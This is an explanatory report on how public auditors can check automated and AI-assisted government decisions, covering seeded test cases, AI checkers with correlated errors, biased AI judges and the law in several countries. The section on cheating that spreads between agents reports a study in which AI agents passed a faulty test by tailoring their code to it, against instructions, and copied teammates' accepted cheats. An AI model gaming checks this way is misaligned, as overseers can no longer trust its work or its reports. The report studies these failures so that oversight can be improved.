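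The auditor can check whether the decisions were right by arranging a blind second review. A second expert judges a random sample of cases from the original evidence, without seeing the machine's output or the first reviewer's decision. The auditor then compares the expert's judgment with both. The Supervisor also describes a version in which the second person checks the first reviewer's decision. That costs less, but the second person may simply agree.

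The same approach can measure automation bias directly. For a random half of cases, the software hides its recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a decision. Suppose reviewers get 80 percent of the difficult cases right when they decide first, but only 55 percent when they see a wrong recommendation first. Seeing the wrong recommendation has lowered their accuracy by 25 percentage points.

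When errors are rare, a second review gives a poor estimate of how many the original reviewers catch. If the system is wrong in one case in 200, a second review of 2,000 cases will find about ten errors. If the original reviewers caught six of the ten, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 31 to 83 percent. The experts doing the second review will also make some mistakes.

### Seeded cases

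The auditor can create extra errors to test reviewers with. Seeded cases, which contain known errors, are mixed in with real cases without reviewers knowing which are which. Airport security already uses this method. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and shows screeners whether they caught each one. The Supervisor suggests that similar tests could keep reviewers of automated decisions alert.

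Suppose an auditor places 100 wrong recommendations among 10,000 real cases and the reviewers catch 60. The catch rate in the test is 60 percent, but with a different 100 cases they might have caught 55 or 66. Statisticians measure this chance variation with the standard error:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points.

A 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives about 50 to 70 percent. The Wilson interval, a slightly more accurate formula, gives 50 to 69 percent. If the system makes 1,000 wrong recommendations a year, reviewers with a catch rate in this range would miss about 310 to 500 of them. Halving the range's width would take about 400 seeded cases.

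The calculation treats every seeded case as a separate test. If two reviewers handled most of the cases, or if most contained the same kind of mistake, the real uncertainty is greater.

A reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 100 errors, so the auditor must also measure how often reviewers overrule correct recommendations. The auditor can get that figure from the blind second review.

The seeded errors also have to resemble real ones. If every seeded case has a glaring error, such as a claimant born in 1850, the reviewers will look better at catching errors than they are. An auditor can take mistakes found in appeals or second reviews and change the names and details. But somebody noticed those mistakes, so the auditor should add some subtler ones, such as a summary that leaves out a single sentence.

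Too many seeded cases would distort the result, because people search more carefully when they expect to find something. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A training exercise in which half the cases are wrong will therefore probably overestimate how many errors the same staff catch in routine work.

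### The ethics of seeding real casework

Seeding errors is riskier in a benefits office than at an airport, where the false image disappears as soon as the screener responds. If the auditor altered the recommendation for a real claimant and the caseworker missed the error, the claimant could lose her income. The auditor should therefore use invented claimants as well as invented errors. The agency also needs a reliable way to stop each invented case before it leads to a payment, a fine or a letter, and to keep it out of official statistics and the data used to train the next model.

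Invented cases still take time away from real ones. In the office with four minutes per claim, 100 of them would take less than seven hours, which seems a reasonable amount of time to spend learning how many errors get through. The harm could be much greater in a hospital, where an invented patient with sepsis might draw a nurse away from someone who is actually ill. Hospitals should therefore run these tests in a simulation or on a copy of old records.

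Staff would be right to object to secret tests. The agency should tell them that seeded cases will appear over the coming months, without saying which cases or when, and explain the results afterwards. Some may be more careful as a result, but if the programme is permanent, the extra care benefits real claimants too.

The agency should not use the results to punish individuals. If each of ten reviewers gets ten seeded cases, a score of six out of ten is weak evidence about any one of them. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may also start rejecting good recommendations to be safe, or warn one another about cases they suspect are seeded. And if they missed 40 errors because they had four minutes to check a letter that needs 20, disciplining them would be the blame-shifting that Green describes.

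An auditor can reduce these problems by starting with an announced test on invented cases, away from live work. Reviewers usually do their best when they know they are being tested, so they will probably catch more errors than they do in everyday work. If they still catch only 60 percent, the auditor has already shown that the human check is weak, without having to put false cases into the live system.

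## Using AI to check AI

Reviewing a million decisions at four minutes each would take people about 67,000 hours, a year's work for roughly 50 employees. Agencies therefore have a strong reason to give some of the work to an AI checker, a system that tests, grades or monitors another AI system's output. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) note in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that models are cheaper, faster and more plentiful than human graders.

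| Type of checker | How it works | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A second model that grades outputs | It reads the same medical letter as the first model and marks the summary as complete or incomplete | Errors it would have made itself |
| Anomaly detection on logs | Software learns what ordinary records look like and flags unusual ones | Errors so common that they look ordinary |
| Automated test cases | A model writes thousands of invented cases with expected answers and runs them through the system | Situations missing from the test set, and cases where the expected answer is wrong |

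An anomaly detector would easily have found the IRS employee who was supposedly handling 603 chats at once. It would probably have missed the employees with believable averages, many of whom were also handling several chats at once. Automated tests are useful for repeating an experiment on thousands of letters, such as moving one sentence from page nine to page one. Most of the research is on "judges", models that grade other models' outputs.

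### Errors that get past a checker

Suppose a benefits agency makes a million decisions a year and 2 percent of them, or 20,000, are wrong. A checker that catches 90 percent of the errors finds 18,000 and leaves 2,000.

This assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch every error. But both systems may make the same mistake on some cases. For example, both might misread the rule on who counts as living alone, so the checker would reach the same wrong answer and flag nothing. If half of the 20,000 errors are shared, the checker misses those 10,000 and a tenth of the rest, or 11,000 in total.

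The checker will also flag some decisions that are right. The table assumes that it does so 5 percent of the time.

| | No shared errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Errors the checker catches | 18,000 | 9,000 |
| Errors it leaves | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| False alarms (5% of 980,000 right decisions) | 49,000 | 49,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 16% |

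Even without shared errors, people have to sort 49,000 false flags from 18,000 true ones. At four minutes each, that takes about 4,500 hours, or between three and four people for a year, which is still far fewer than 50. But human reviewers also make mistakes, and if they upheld only 60 percent of the true flags, 9,200 wrong decisions would remain.

An agency could honestly report that its AI checker catches 90 percent of errors when it catches only 45 percent in real use. This can happen if staff test the checker on errors they invented, which the system being checked might never make. The test therefore has to include mistakes that the system really made and that somebody found without the checker's help.

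### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, on average across pairs, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

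Models from the same company made the same mistakes more often. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Some of this agreement probably comes from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, but an agency's hard cases can have tempting wrong answers too. Errors were also correlated when 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, a task closer to administrative work.

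Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to mark the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer was marked right whenever the marking model had given the same one, and understated the accuracy of better models, because their right answers were marked wrong on questions the marking model had got wrong. An agency that upgrades its main system but keeps an old checker could therefore see the system's measured accuracy fall when its real accuracy has risen.

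The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it can't be put straight into the calculation for the benefits agency. How often two models accept the same false claim depends on how often each one errs and how closely their errors coincide. Gorbett and colleagues give the formula:

share of false claims both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that the first model and the checker accept, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. Suppose the first model accepts 10 percent of false claims and the checker accepts 5 percent. With unrelated errors, both would accept 5 false claims in every 1,000. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept about 29, and with 0.26, about 22.

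Those two correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs of models from the same family and from different families. They tested 15 models on five datasets, using both the models' written answers and readings of their internal calculations. The correlations and the results below come from the internal readings. Choosing a checker from another family made little difference to how many errors got through. With one way of reading the calculations, 9.8 percent of false claims got past both models in same-family pairs, compared with 8.9 percent in mixed pairs. With another, the same-family pairs did slightly better. An agency choosing a checker should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

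The same researchers propose a test that doesn't require the auditor to know the right answers. The auditor asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether a claimant's income is above the limit and whether it is at or below it. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if both models accept both, they share an error. But two models that confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one will pass, so the test shows only the minimum number of shared errors.

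In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models judge 39 models' written answers to questions from a set of 8,707, without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. One judge accepted 71 percent of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67 percent from a rival, although the smaller model had scored 41 percent and the rival 51 percent on multiple-choice versions of the questions. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that similarity causes the higher marks.

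They also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike. This makes checkers less useful, but better models can still leave fewer errors behind. If a new model cut the agency's errors from 20,000 to 5,000, and three-quarters of those were shared, the checker would catch only 1,125 and leave 3,875, which is still far fewer than 11,000.

### Models that favour their own answers

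The models in those two studies are now old. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked about patient care, then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one.

The researchers compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the average ranking the other seven models gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. The gap ranged from about a third of a place to almost three places.

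Comparing different judges' verdicts on the same answer separates bias from quality. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4 percent of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked it first overall, so that figure alone doesn't show extreme favouritism. By the researchers' measure, its bias was just under one place in the ranking.

Hiding the names doesn't prevent the bias, which shrank slightly when the researchers revealed them. Removing the marking criteria made almost no difference. The judges also preferred long answers, with a doubling in length associated with a rise of 1.31 places. A hospital that used such a judge to compare AI scribes might reward the one that padded its notes. The bias was smaller, at 0.5 to 0.6 places, in 200 simulated consultations. The researchers had not yet finished comparing the judges' rankings with doctors' rankings, so the other models'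 average shows that the judges differ, but not which is right.

Other studies suggest that some apparent favouritism is deserved. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. Harmful bias remained, particularly on questions that the judge itself had trouble answering. This bias decreased when the judge reasoned at length before giving its verdict. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier findings to allow for judges that were bad at the task. Only 51 percent of the examples remained statistically significant, but those accounted for about 90 percent of the self-preference measured.

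The bias also varies between models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one of Google's small Gemma models overestimated its own score on a health test by nearly 11 points, while Meta's Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves. An agency should therefore measure its own checker's bias by comparing the checker's verdicts with people's, rather than assume the bias is average.

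### Why more checkers add little

A panel of AI models might catch errors that a single model would miss. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models had to decide whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct.

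The number of independent votes a panel is worth depends on the average correlation between its members' errors, which was 0.391:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

If the nine judges' errors were uncorrelated, the panel would be worth nine independent votes. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 percent of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost every time. Some of the errors are debatable because people also disagree about many of these sentences. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 to 2.5 votes on three other datasets, including one on which it was 93 percent accurate.

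*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models in the study failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. Voting can't correct these errors because no model gives the right answer. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. The answer key for these problems should also be checked, since it could be wrong. Chen estimated a rate of only about 2 percent from the correlations between pairs of models, so an auditor who measures how often two checkers fail together may underestimate how often all the models in a large panel do.

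A check that works differently from a language model is likely to add more than a second language model would. For example, an ordinary program can recalculate a benefit from payroll records. Those records also contain errors, but there is little reason to expect them to match the language model's.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agencies may also use teams of AI agents, some doing the work and others checking it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether agents in such teams copy one another's reward hacking, which means getting a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

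Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests had a wrong expected answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When working alone, 7 percent cheated, but 94 percent did after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

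In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the team's shared record cheated too, although the record nearly always labelled the cheat as rejected.

The reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it was checking, so a model can catch violations by copies of itself. This was a relatively easy case, because the rule was written down and the evidence was in the code. A reviewer that misunderstands a benefit rule in the same way as the caseworking agent has no such evidence of the mistake. The experiment also shows that detecting a cheat doesn't stop it from spreading if other agents can still see it.

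Vaid measured what the workers did after seeing a cheat, so the study doesn't show that checkers start cheating or become lenient when they work in the same team. Vaid also did not test whether reviewers lower their standards after reading cheats that the system had accepted. That is a plausible risk, and an agency can easily guard against it by keeping the checker's memory separate from the team's shared record. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

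Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early enough. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. But when the system had already accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning.

All the tasks involved programming, and most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Researchers have yet to test whether agents processing benefit claims would copy one another's shortcuts, and the answer may depend on the model.

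### Who checks the checker?

Vaid also used AI to identify the cheating. A program flagged suspicious code, and language models that weren't told which experimental group the code came from then confirmed or rejected the flags. They confirmed 78 percent of the flags in the first experiment and at least 99 percent in the next six, after Vaid had revised the program. The language models could be wrong too, and using more models to check them might not reveal this, because they might all share the same errors.

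An agency can avoid an endless chain of AIs checking AIs by having people grade a random sample of cases in a blind review, like the one that tests human reviewers. The work is manageable because a random sample of 1,000 gives an auditor almost as precise an estimate for ten million decisions as for one million.

The agency can then use the sample to correct the checker's figure for all the cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out the method:

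corrected rate = checker's rate in all cases − (checker's rate in the sample − people's rate in the sample).

In an invented example, a checker reads 100,000 AI-written summaries of medical letters and marks 28 percent as incomplete. People grade a random 500 of them.

| | People say incomplete | People say complete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker says incomplete | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| Checker says complete | 15 | 335 | 350 |
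| Total | 125 | 375 | 500 |

In the sample, the checker marks 30 percent of summaries as incomplete and people mark 25 percent, so the checker overstates the rate by 5 percentage points. The checker marks 28 percent of all the summaries as incomplete, which gives a corrected rate of 28 − 5 = 23 percent. This is lower than the people's 25 percent because the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of summaries that the checker marks as incomplete.

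The uncertainty comes mainly from how much the checker and the people disagree. Score each disagreement as +1 if only the checker says "incomplete" and −1 if only the people do. These scores have a variance of 0.1075 across the 500 summaries, and the checker's verdicts on all 100,000 have a variance of 0.2016. The standard error is

√(0.1075 / 500 + 0.2016 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0147.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95 percent range of 2.9 points either way, or about 20 to 26 percent. With the people's grades alone, the range would be 3.8 points either way, and they would have to grade about 860 summaries to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

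This method needs no assumptions about how good the checker is, but a bad checker can make the estimate less precise. The benefits agency's checker finds 18,000 errors but raises 49,000 false alarms. If people graded 2,000 of the agency's decisions, the estimated error rate from their grades alone would be 2 percent, give or take 0.6 points. Correcting the checker's figure instead would widen the margin to about 1 point. In that case the auditor should use the estimate from the people's grades alone, and use the checker's flags to help choose which further cases to grade.

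People grade the sample independently of both systems, so it reveals errors that the systems share. The agency can use it to estimate how many of these errors there are, but not to identify every decision affected. If 40 of the 2,000 graded decisions are wrong, and 15 of those concern the rule about living alone, the agency can search for every decision that used that rule.

People need to grade unflagged cases as well as flagged ones. Even if they find no errors in 1,000 random unflagged decisions, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 2,800 wrong decisions among the 933,000 that the checker passed.

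The sample also has to come from the same mix of cases as the total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that prediction-powered inference can otherwise give a biased answer, as it might if an agency graded its sample last year and the claims have since changed. They prefer an older formula based on how often the judge accepts right answers and wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. If half the answers are right, the judge will accept 60 percent of them, and the formula recovers the true figure:

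(0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50.

This still works if the share of right answers changes, as long as the judge's two rates stay the same. A new model version or an unfamiliar type of claim could change those rates, so the agency would need to grade a new sample.

### How public auditors use AI themselves

Auditors also have more documents than they can read. Heyaca and Pallotta (2026) consulted 15 audit institutions from 14 countries and the EU for their OECD review, *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*. The institutions were using or exploring AI to spot anomalies, process documents, manage knowledge and predict risks. Adoption was at an early stage, with a gap between pilots and routine use. The main obstacles included scattered data and a lack of technical staff.

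The Netherlands Court of Audit has gone beyond experimenting with AI and used it in an audit of public money for energy saving, published in early 2026. *Using AI and Data Analysis in a Performance Audit* (Ligthart, Lampers et al., 2026) describes the work. Dutch law requires organisations that use a lot of energy to take every energy-saving measure that pays for itself within five years. The auditors relied heavily on AI to work out how far government incentives overlapped with measures that were already compulsory. An audit like this is a good place to use a human-graded sample, because a systematic mistake in matching incentives to measures would distort the main finding.

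Sweden's auditor general, Christina Gellerbrant Hagberg (2026), writes in *From Mystery to Practice* that the audit office had used Microsoft's Copilot throughout the organisation for six months. She considers the change in employees' mindset more important than the technology. The office chose to start with existing secure tools, practical learning and experiments in daily work rather than a large technical programme. This is a sensible way to learn what a tool can do, but when the tool's output becomes evidence for a finding, the office needs the same records that it would demand from an agency.

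The inspector general for the US veterans' department uses Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire answers and physical observations from inspections of health facilities, as Graham (2026) reports in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*. The same office has criticised the health service for letting clinicians use this tool without proper testing and monitoring. These positions are compatible because an inspector can compare a summary with the transcript before relying on it. But if a hospital and its inspector use the same model, their summaries may omit the same fact. Inspectors can check for such omissions by reading a random sample of the transcripts in full.

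### Does AI make government easier to inspect?

Caputo argues that AI could make government both more capable and easier to oversee. He says these two aims have conflicted since the 19th century because agencies needed experts to deal with complex problems, and the experts' work was too complex for courts, legislators and the public to follow. Procedures meant to make agencies explain themselves added more complexity. Changing one number, a limit on fine-particle air pollution, recently took US regulators three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page introduction.

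Few people outside the agency could read all of that. Caputo expects AI to translate technical material, identify the assumptions behind a decision and let outsiders ask questions about a large record at much lower cost. He would also require a dossier for each AI system an agency uses in its decisions, recording the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. He thinks current technology could support this with proper testing, but he considers it more speculative to use AI to verify whether an agency's reasoning is correct.

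The argument is strongest when a person can easily check what the AI finds. A small charity could ask a model to find every comment about childhood asthma among the 700,000 and point out where the agency responded. Its staff could open each passage and confirm that it exists, even if the model is unreliable. They would find it much harder to confirm that the agency had ignored the subject, because the model might have missed the response. If the agency had used a similar model to sort the comments, both models might have missed the same ones, and the charity would have to read a random sample to find out.

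## Who may audit and with what powers

An auditor needs independence from the people who run the system, access to it, the skill to test it, and some power to make them change it. Each of the usual arrangements is weak on at least one of these. For example, an audit office may have no right to see a benefits model's logs even if it knows how to test the model, or it may have full legal access but no staff who can interpret what it receives.

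| Who checks | Independence | Access | Technical skill | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme audit institution | Strong, usually protected by law | Strong inside government, weaker at suppliers | Uneven, because specialists are scarce | Usually none, so it relies on parliament |
| Regulator | Fairly strong, though it belongs to the same state | Set by law, and may include suppliers | Uneven | Can order changes and sometimes impose fines |
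| The agency itself, under a legal duty | None | Everything except what the supplier withholds | Uneven | Complete, if managers choose to use it |
| Paid outside auditor | Depends on who chooses and pays | Whatever the client allows | Can be high | None |
| Validation team inside the agency | Partial | Nearly complete | High, if the agency pays for it | Can block a system, if managers have agreed to this |

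### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit has a constitutional status that ministers can't easily interfere with, and a legal right to see ministries' records. In 2022 it relied on both to audit individual algorithms, which few supreme audit institutions had done.

The Netherlands Court of Audit first needed a standard to audit algorithms against, because the Dutch government had no set of basic requirements for them. The court's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) set out a framework with five parts: governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, general IT controls such as access rights and back-ups, and ethics. The court turned existing standards and guidelines into specific points to check, each with its risk and the questions to ask. According to the INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, it also tested whether the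 framework was useful in practice.

The Netherlands Court of Audit chose nine algorithms in current use, some of them simple. It looked for algorithms with a large effect on citizens or businesses and a high risk of misuse, and for a mix of policy areas and types. It published the results on 18 May 2022.

| Organisation | What the algorithm did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-testing office | Helped decide who was medically fit to drive | Met all basic requirements |
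| Judicial collection agency | Matched traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all basic requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checked whether benefit payments were in order | Met all basic requirements |
| Enterprise agency | Helped decide which businesses got COVID-19 support | Failed on IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax authority | Helped award housing benefit | Failed on IT controls |
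| Social Insurance Bank | Assessed applications for the state pension | Failed on IT controls |
| Police | Forecast where and when incidents were likely | Failed on several counts, including no check for bias |
| Migration directorate | Checked whether foreigners were already registered | Failed on several counts, including no agreement on who was responsible for what |
| Identity data office | Assessed the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several counts, including no way to verify that the algorithm worked |

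Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data, so someone could have corrupted or leaked the data. This problem has little to do with AI, and public auditors have been checking access rights for decades. An audit office with no machine-learning specialists could have found half of the failures in the table.

Auditing the software that judges passport photographs would take more specialised work. The identity office had outsourced the algorithm and could not check whether it judged photographs correctly, which the court warned could lead to discrimination. To find out, an auditor would have to submit photographs of known quality showing people of different skin colours and ages, and compare the rejection rates. The office had also not assessed the consequences for data protection.

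A pass meant that an algorithm met the basic requirements. The court did not count wrong decisions, so the audit doesn't show how often the software that assesses Dutch drivers' fitness to drive was mistaken.

The Netherlands Court of Audit could recommend changes after the audit but could not order the organisations to make them. It recommended written agreements with suppliers, better IT controls and regular checks for bias. The state secretary for digitisation promised to work on the faults with the organisations concerned, but the court called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" and asked the responsible minister to step in. Nearly four years later, in February 2026, NL Times reported that the police were discontinuing the forecasting system.

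Some audit institutions, including those of Spain and France, can act as courts to recover misused public funds (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing*). This power doesn't help much when a model is biased but the money for it was spent lawfully.

### Twelve countries' preparedness

In March 2026, twelve supreme audit institutions published *Parallel Audit on AI*, the largest joint effort by public auditors so far. All twelve belong to EUROSAI, the European organisation of such institutions. Israel's audit office coordinated the work, and the other participants were the audit offices of Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland.

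The institutions voted to cover nine topics, with more than 92 questions in total. They mostly asked whether governments were ready for AI, including whether they had a strategy, a budget, guidelines, computing capacity, security rules and enough experts. Good answers to these questions would not show that a country's benefits model was fair.

All the countries reported having a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines. Ethical principles often came without consistent tests. Government AI projects tended to measure efficiency and paid less attention to the model's performance and risks. Fewer than half of the countries had a clearly defined AI budget, so in many countries an auditor could not easily tell how much the government was spending on AI. These comparisons are rough because the countries use different definitions and not every institution got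 an answer to every question.

Every country reported a shortage of AI experts. Audit offices compete with other employers for the same few people, and Genaro-Moya and colleagues cite a figure that less than 1 percent of American AI graduates choose government jobs. The audit institutions of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK have tried to make up for this by writing a joint guide to auditing machine learning. The guide helps auditors who can already analyse data, but audit offices still need people with that skill.

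### What the EU will require of agencies

The AI Act relies heavily on agencies and suppliers checking themselves. It counts a system as high-risk if its use is on a list in the Act's Annex III, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The list includes systems that decide whether people are entitled to essential public benefits, according to the European Commission's *Essential Services*. A public body that uses a high-risk system will generally have these duties:

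- **Logs.** It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them, and longer if the system's purpose calls for it.
- **Human oversight.** It must give this work to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.
- **Registration.** It must register its use of the system in an EU database, and may not use a system that the supplier has failed to register.
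- **Rights assessment.** Before first using the system, it must set out whom the system will affect, how it could harm them and what staff will do about it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the text of the first three. It also requires agencies to tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make a decision about them, and to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

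Six months is a short time to keep logs. If the caseworker in the earlier example refused the disability claim in March, the log could be gone by the time the auditor arrived in September. Six months would be close to useless for tax audits, since the IRS takes more than a year on average to examine a company's return.

None of these duties applied in December 2026. They were due to begin for the listed uses that August, but an amendment in July postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives the new dates.

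| Type of high-risk system | Old date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as decisions on benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Public authorities' older systems, if nobody changes their design significantly | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

There is therefore no evidence yet of how well agencies comply, but the rules already show which systems will escape them. *Recital 59* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) states that systems which tax and customs authorities use for administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement. The list of high-risk uses has no separate entry for tax, so a model that selects tax returns to check will usually fall outside it. This probably explains why the Dutch finance ministry reported no high-risk algorithms at its tax authority.

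It can be unclear whether a traffic system counts as high-risk. The high-risk list covers safety components in road traffic management, according to Statewatch's *Annex I*, but the 2026 amendment excludes software that only improves performance or convenience, unless its failure would endanger people. The supplier of an adaptive signal could argue that its software only shortens queues, and that separate equipment prevents two conflicting roads from getting a green light together. If the system counts as high-risk, it goes into a national database instead of the EU one, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The duty to assess effects on rights doesn't apply to it, under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*.

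Suppliers can also declare that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. They must still register it, but since the amendment they no longer have to summarise their reasons in the registration, and only the national authorities can now demand to see them. Police, migration and border agencies register their systems in a section closed to the public, as activeMind.legal's *Article 49* sets out. In June 2026, the Commission was still consulting on draft guidelines about what counts as high-risk, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026).

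An agency that does all of this has still not been audited. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor. The supplier of a benefits system assesses its own product, and the agency writes its own rights assessment, which may now reuse parts of its data protection assessment.

National regulators can investigate, and equality bodies can obtain documents through them. Each country decides to what extent its regulator may fine public bodies. A country that exempts public bodies from fines will have to rely on orders and public embarrassment to make them comply.

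The amendment removed one obstacle to auditing for bias. Agencies that use AI may now process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. They may not share the data with other parties and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. These conditions protect people's privacy, but they would also stop an outside auditor from repeating the test on the same data, unless another law gave that auditor access.

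### American and Canadian rules

In the United States, the White House budget office sets the rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. Its main requirements cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before launch, assess their impact, monitor them, train the staff who use them, arrange human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment.

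Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were doing this. They are supposed to stop using a system that doesn't comply, but an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver, which the agency must report to the budget office.

The evidence of compliance is patchy and not encouraging. The IRS lacked testing documents for most of the high-impact uses its inspectorate examined, and the veterans' department never classed its chat tools as high-impact. A missing classification is harder to notice than a missing document, because a system the agency hasn't classified doesn't show up as overdue. These findings cover only two agencies, so they don't show how well the whole government complies.

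Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. A department answers a questionnaire that places its system at one of four levels, from slight, reversible effects to severe, permanent ones. It must publish the result before using the system. At level two and above, experts must review the system, and the department must publish at least a summary of their findings. These experts may come from universities, other public bodies or private firms. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision.

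The directive gives auditors better access than the other two sets of rules do. A department that buys software must keep the right to test it and the right to let outside parties audit it. The government revised the directive in June 2025 and gave departments a year to make existing systems meet the new requirements.

Compliance is again hard to establish. Very few of the tools on the Western University list had a public government assessment, but not all of them fall under the directive. Nobody can calculate an accurate compliance rate until the Treasury Board, which wrote the directive, publishes a list of the systems it covers.

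### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on paid outside auditors. Since July 2023, it has barred employers from using certain automated tools to screen applicants or employees unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates in the city.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law requires ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these, but not for age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though it might then face a lawsuit under older discrimination laws.

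The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or supplier. But the employer or supplier still chooses and pays the auditor and provides the data.

Employers also decide whether the law covers them. The city's rules apply only if the tool's output outweighs every other factor or overrules people's conclusions, so an employer can say that its recruiters give the score less weight. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues searched 391 employers' websites and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not say how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an outsider can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that it doesn't cover.

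The New York state comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department acted mainly on complaints, and had received two in about two years. One reason was that people had trouble complaining. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls about these tools went to the wrong place. Applicants who never learn that software rejected them also don't know they have a reason to complain.

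The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. They had no special access to the hiring tools, but they looked more closely and did not work for the department.

### Who chooses and who pays

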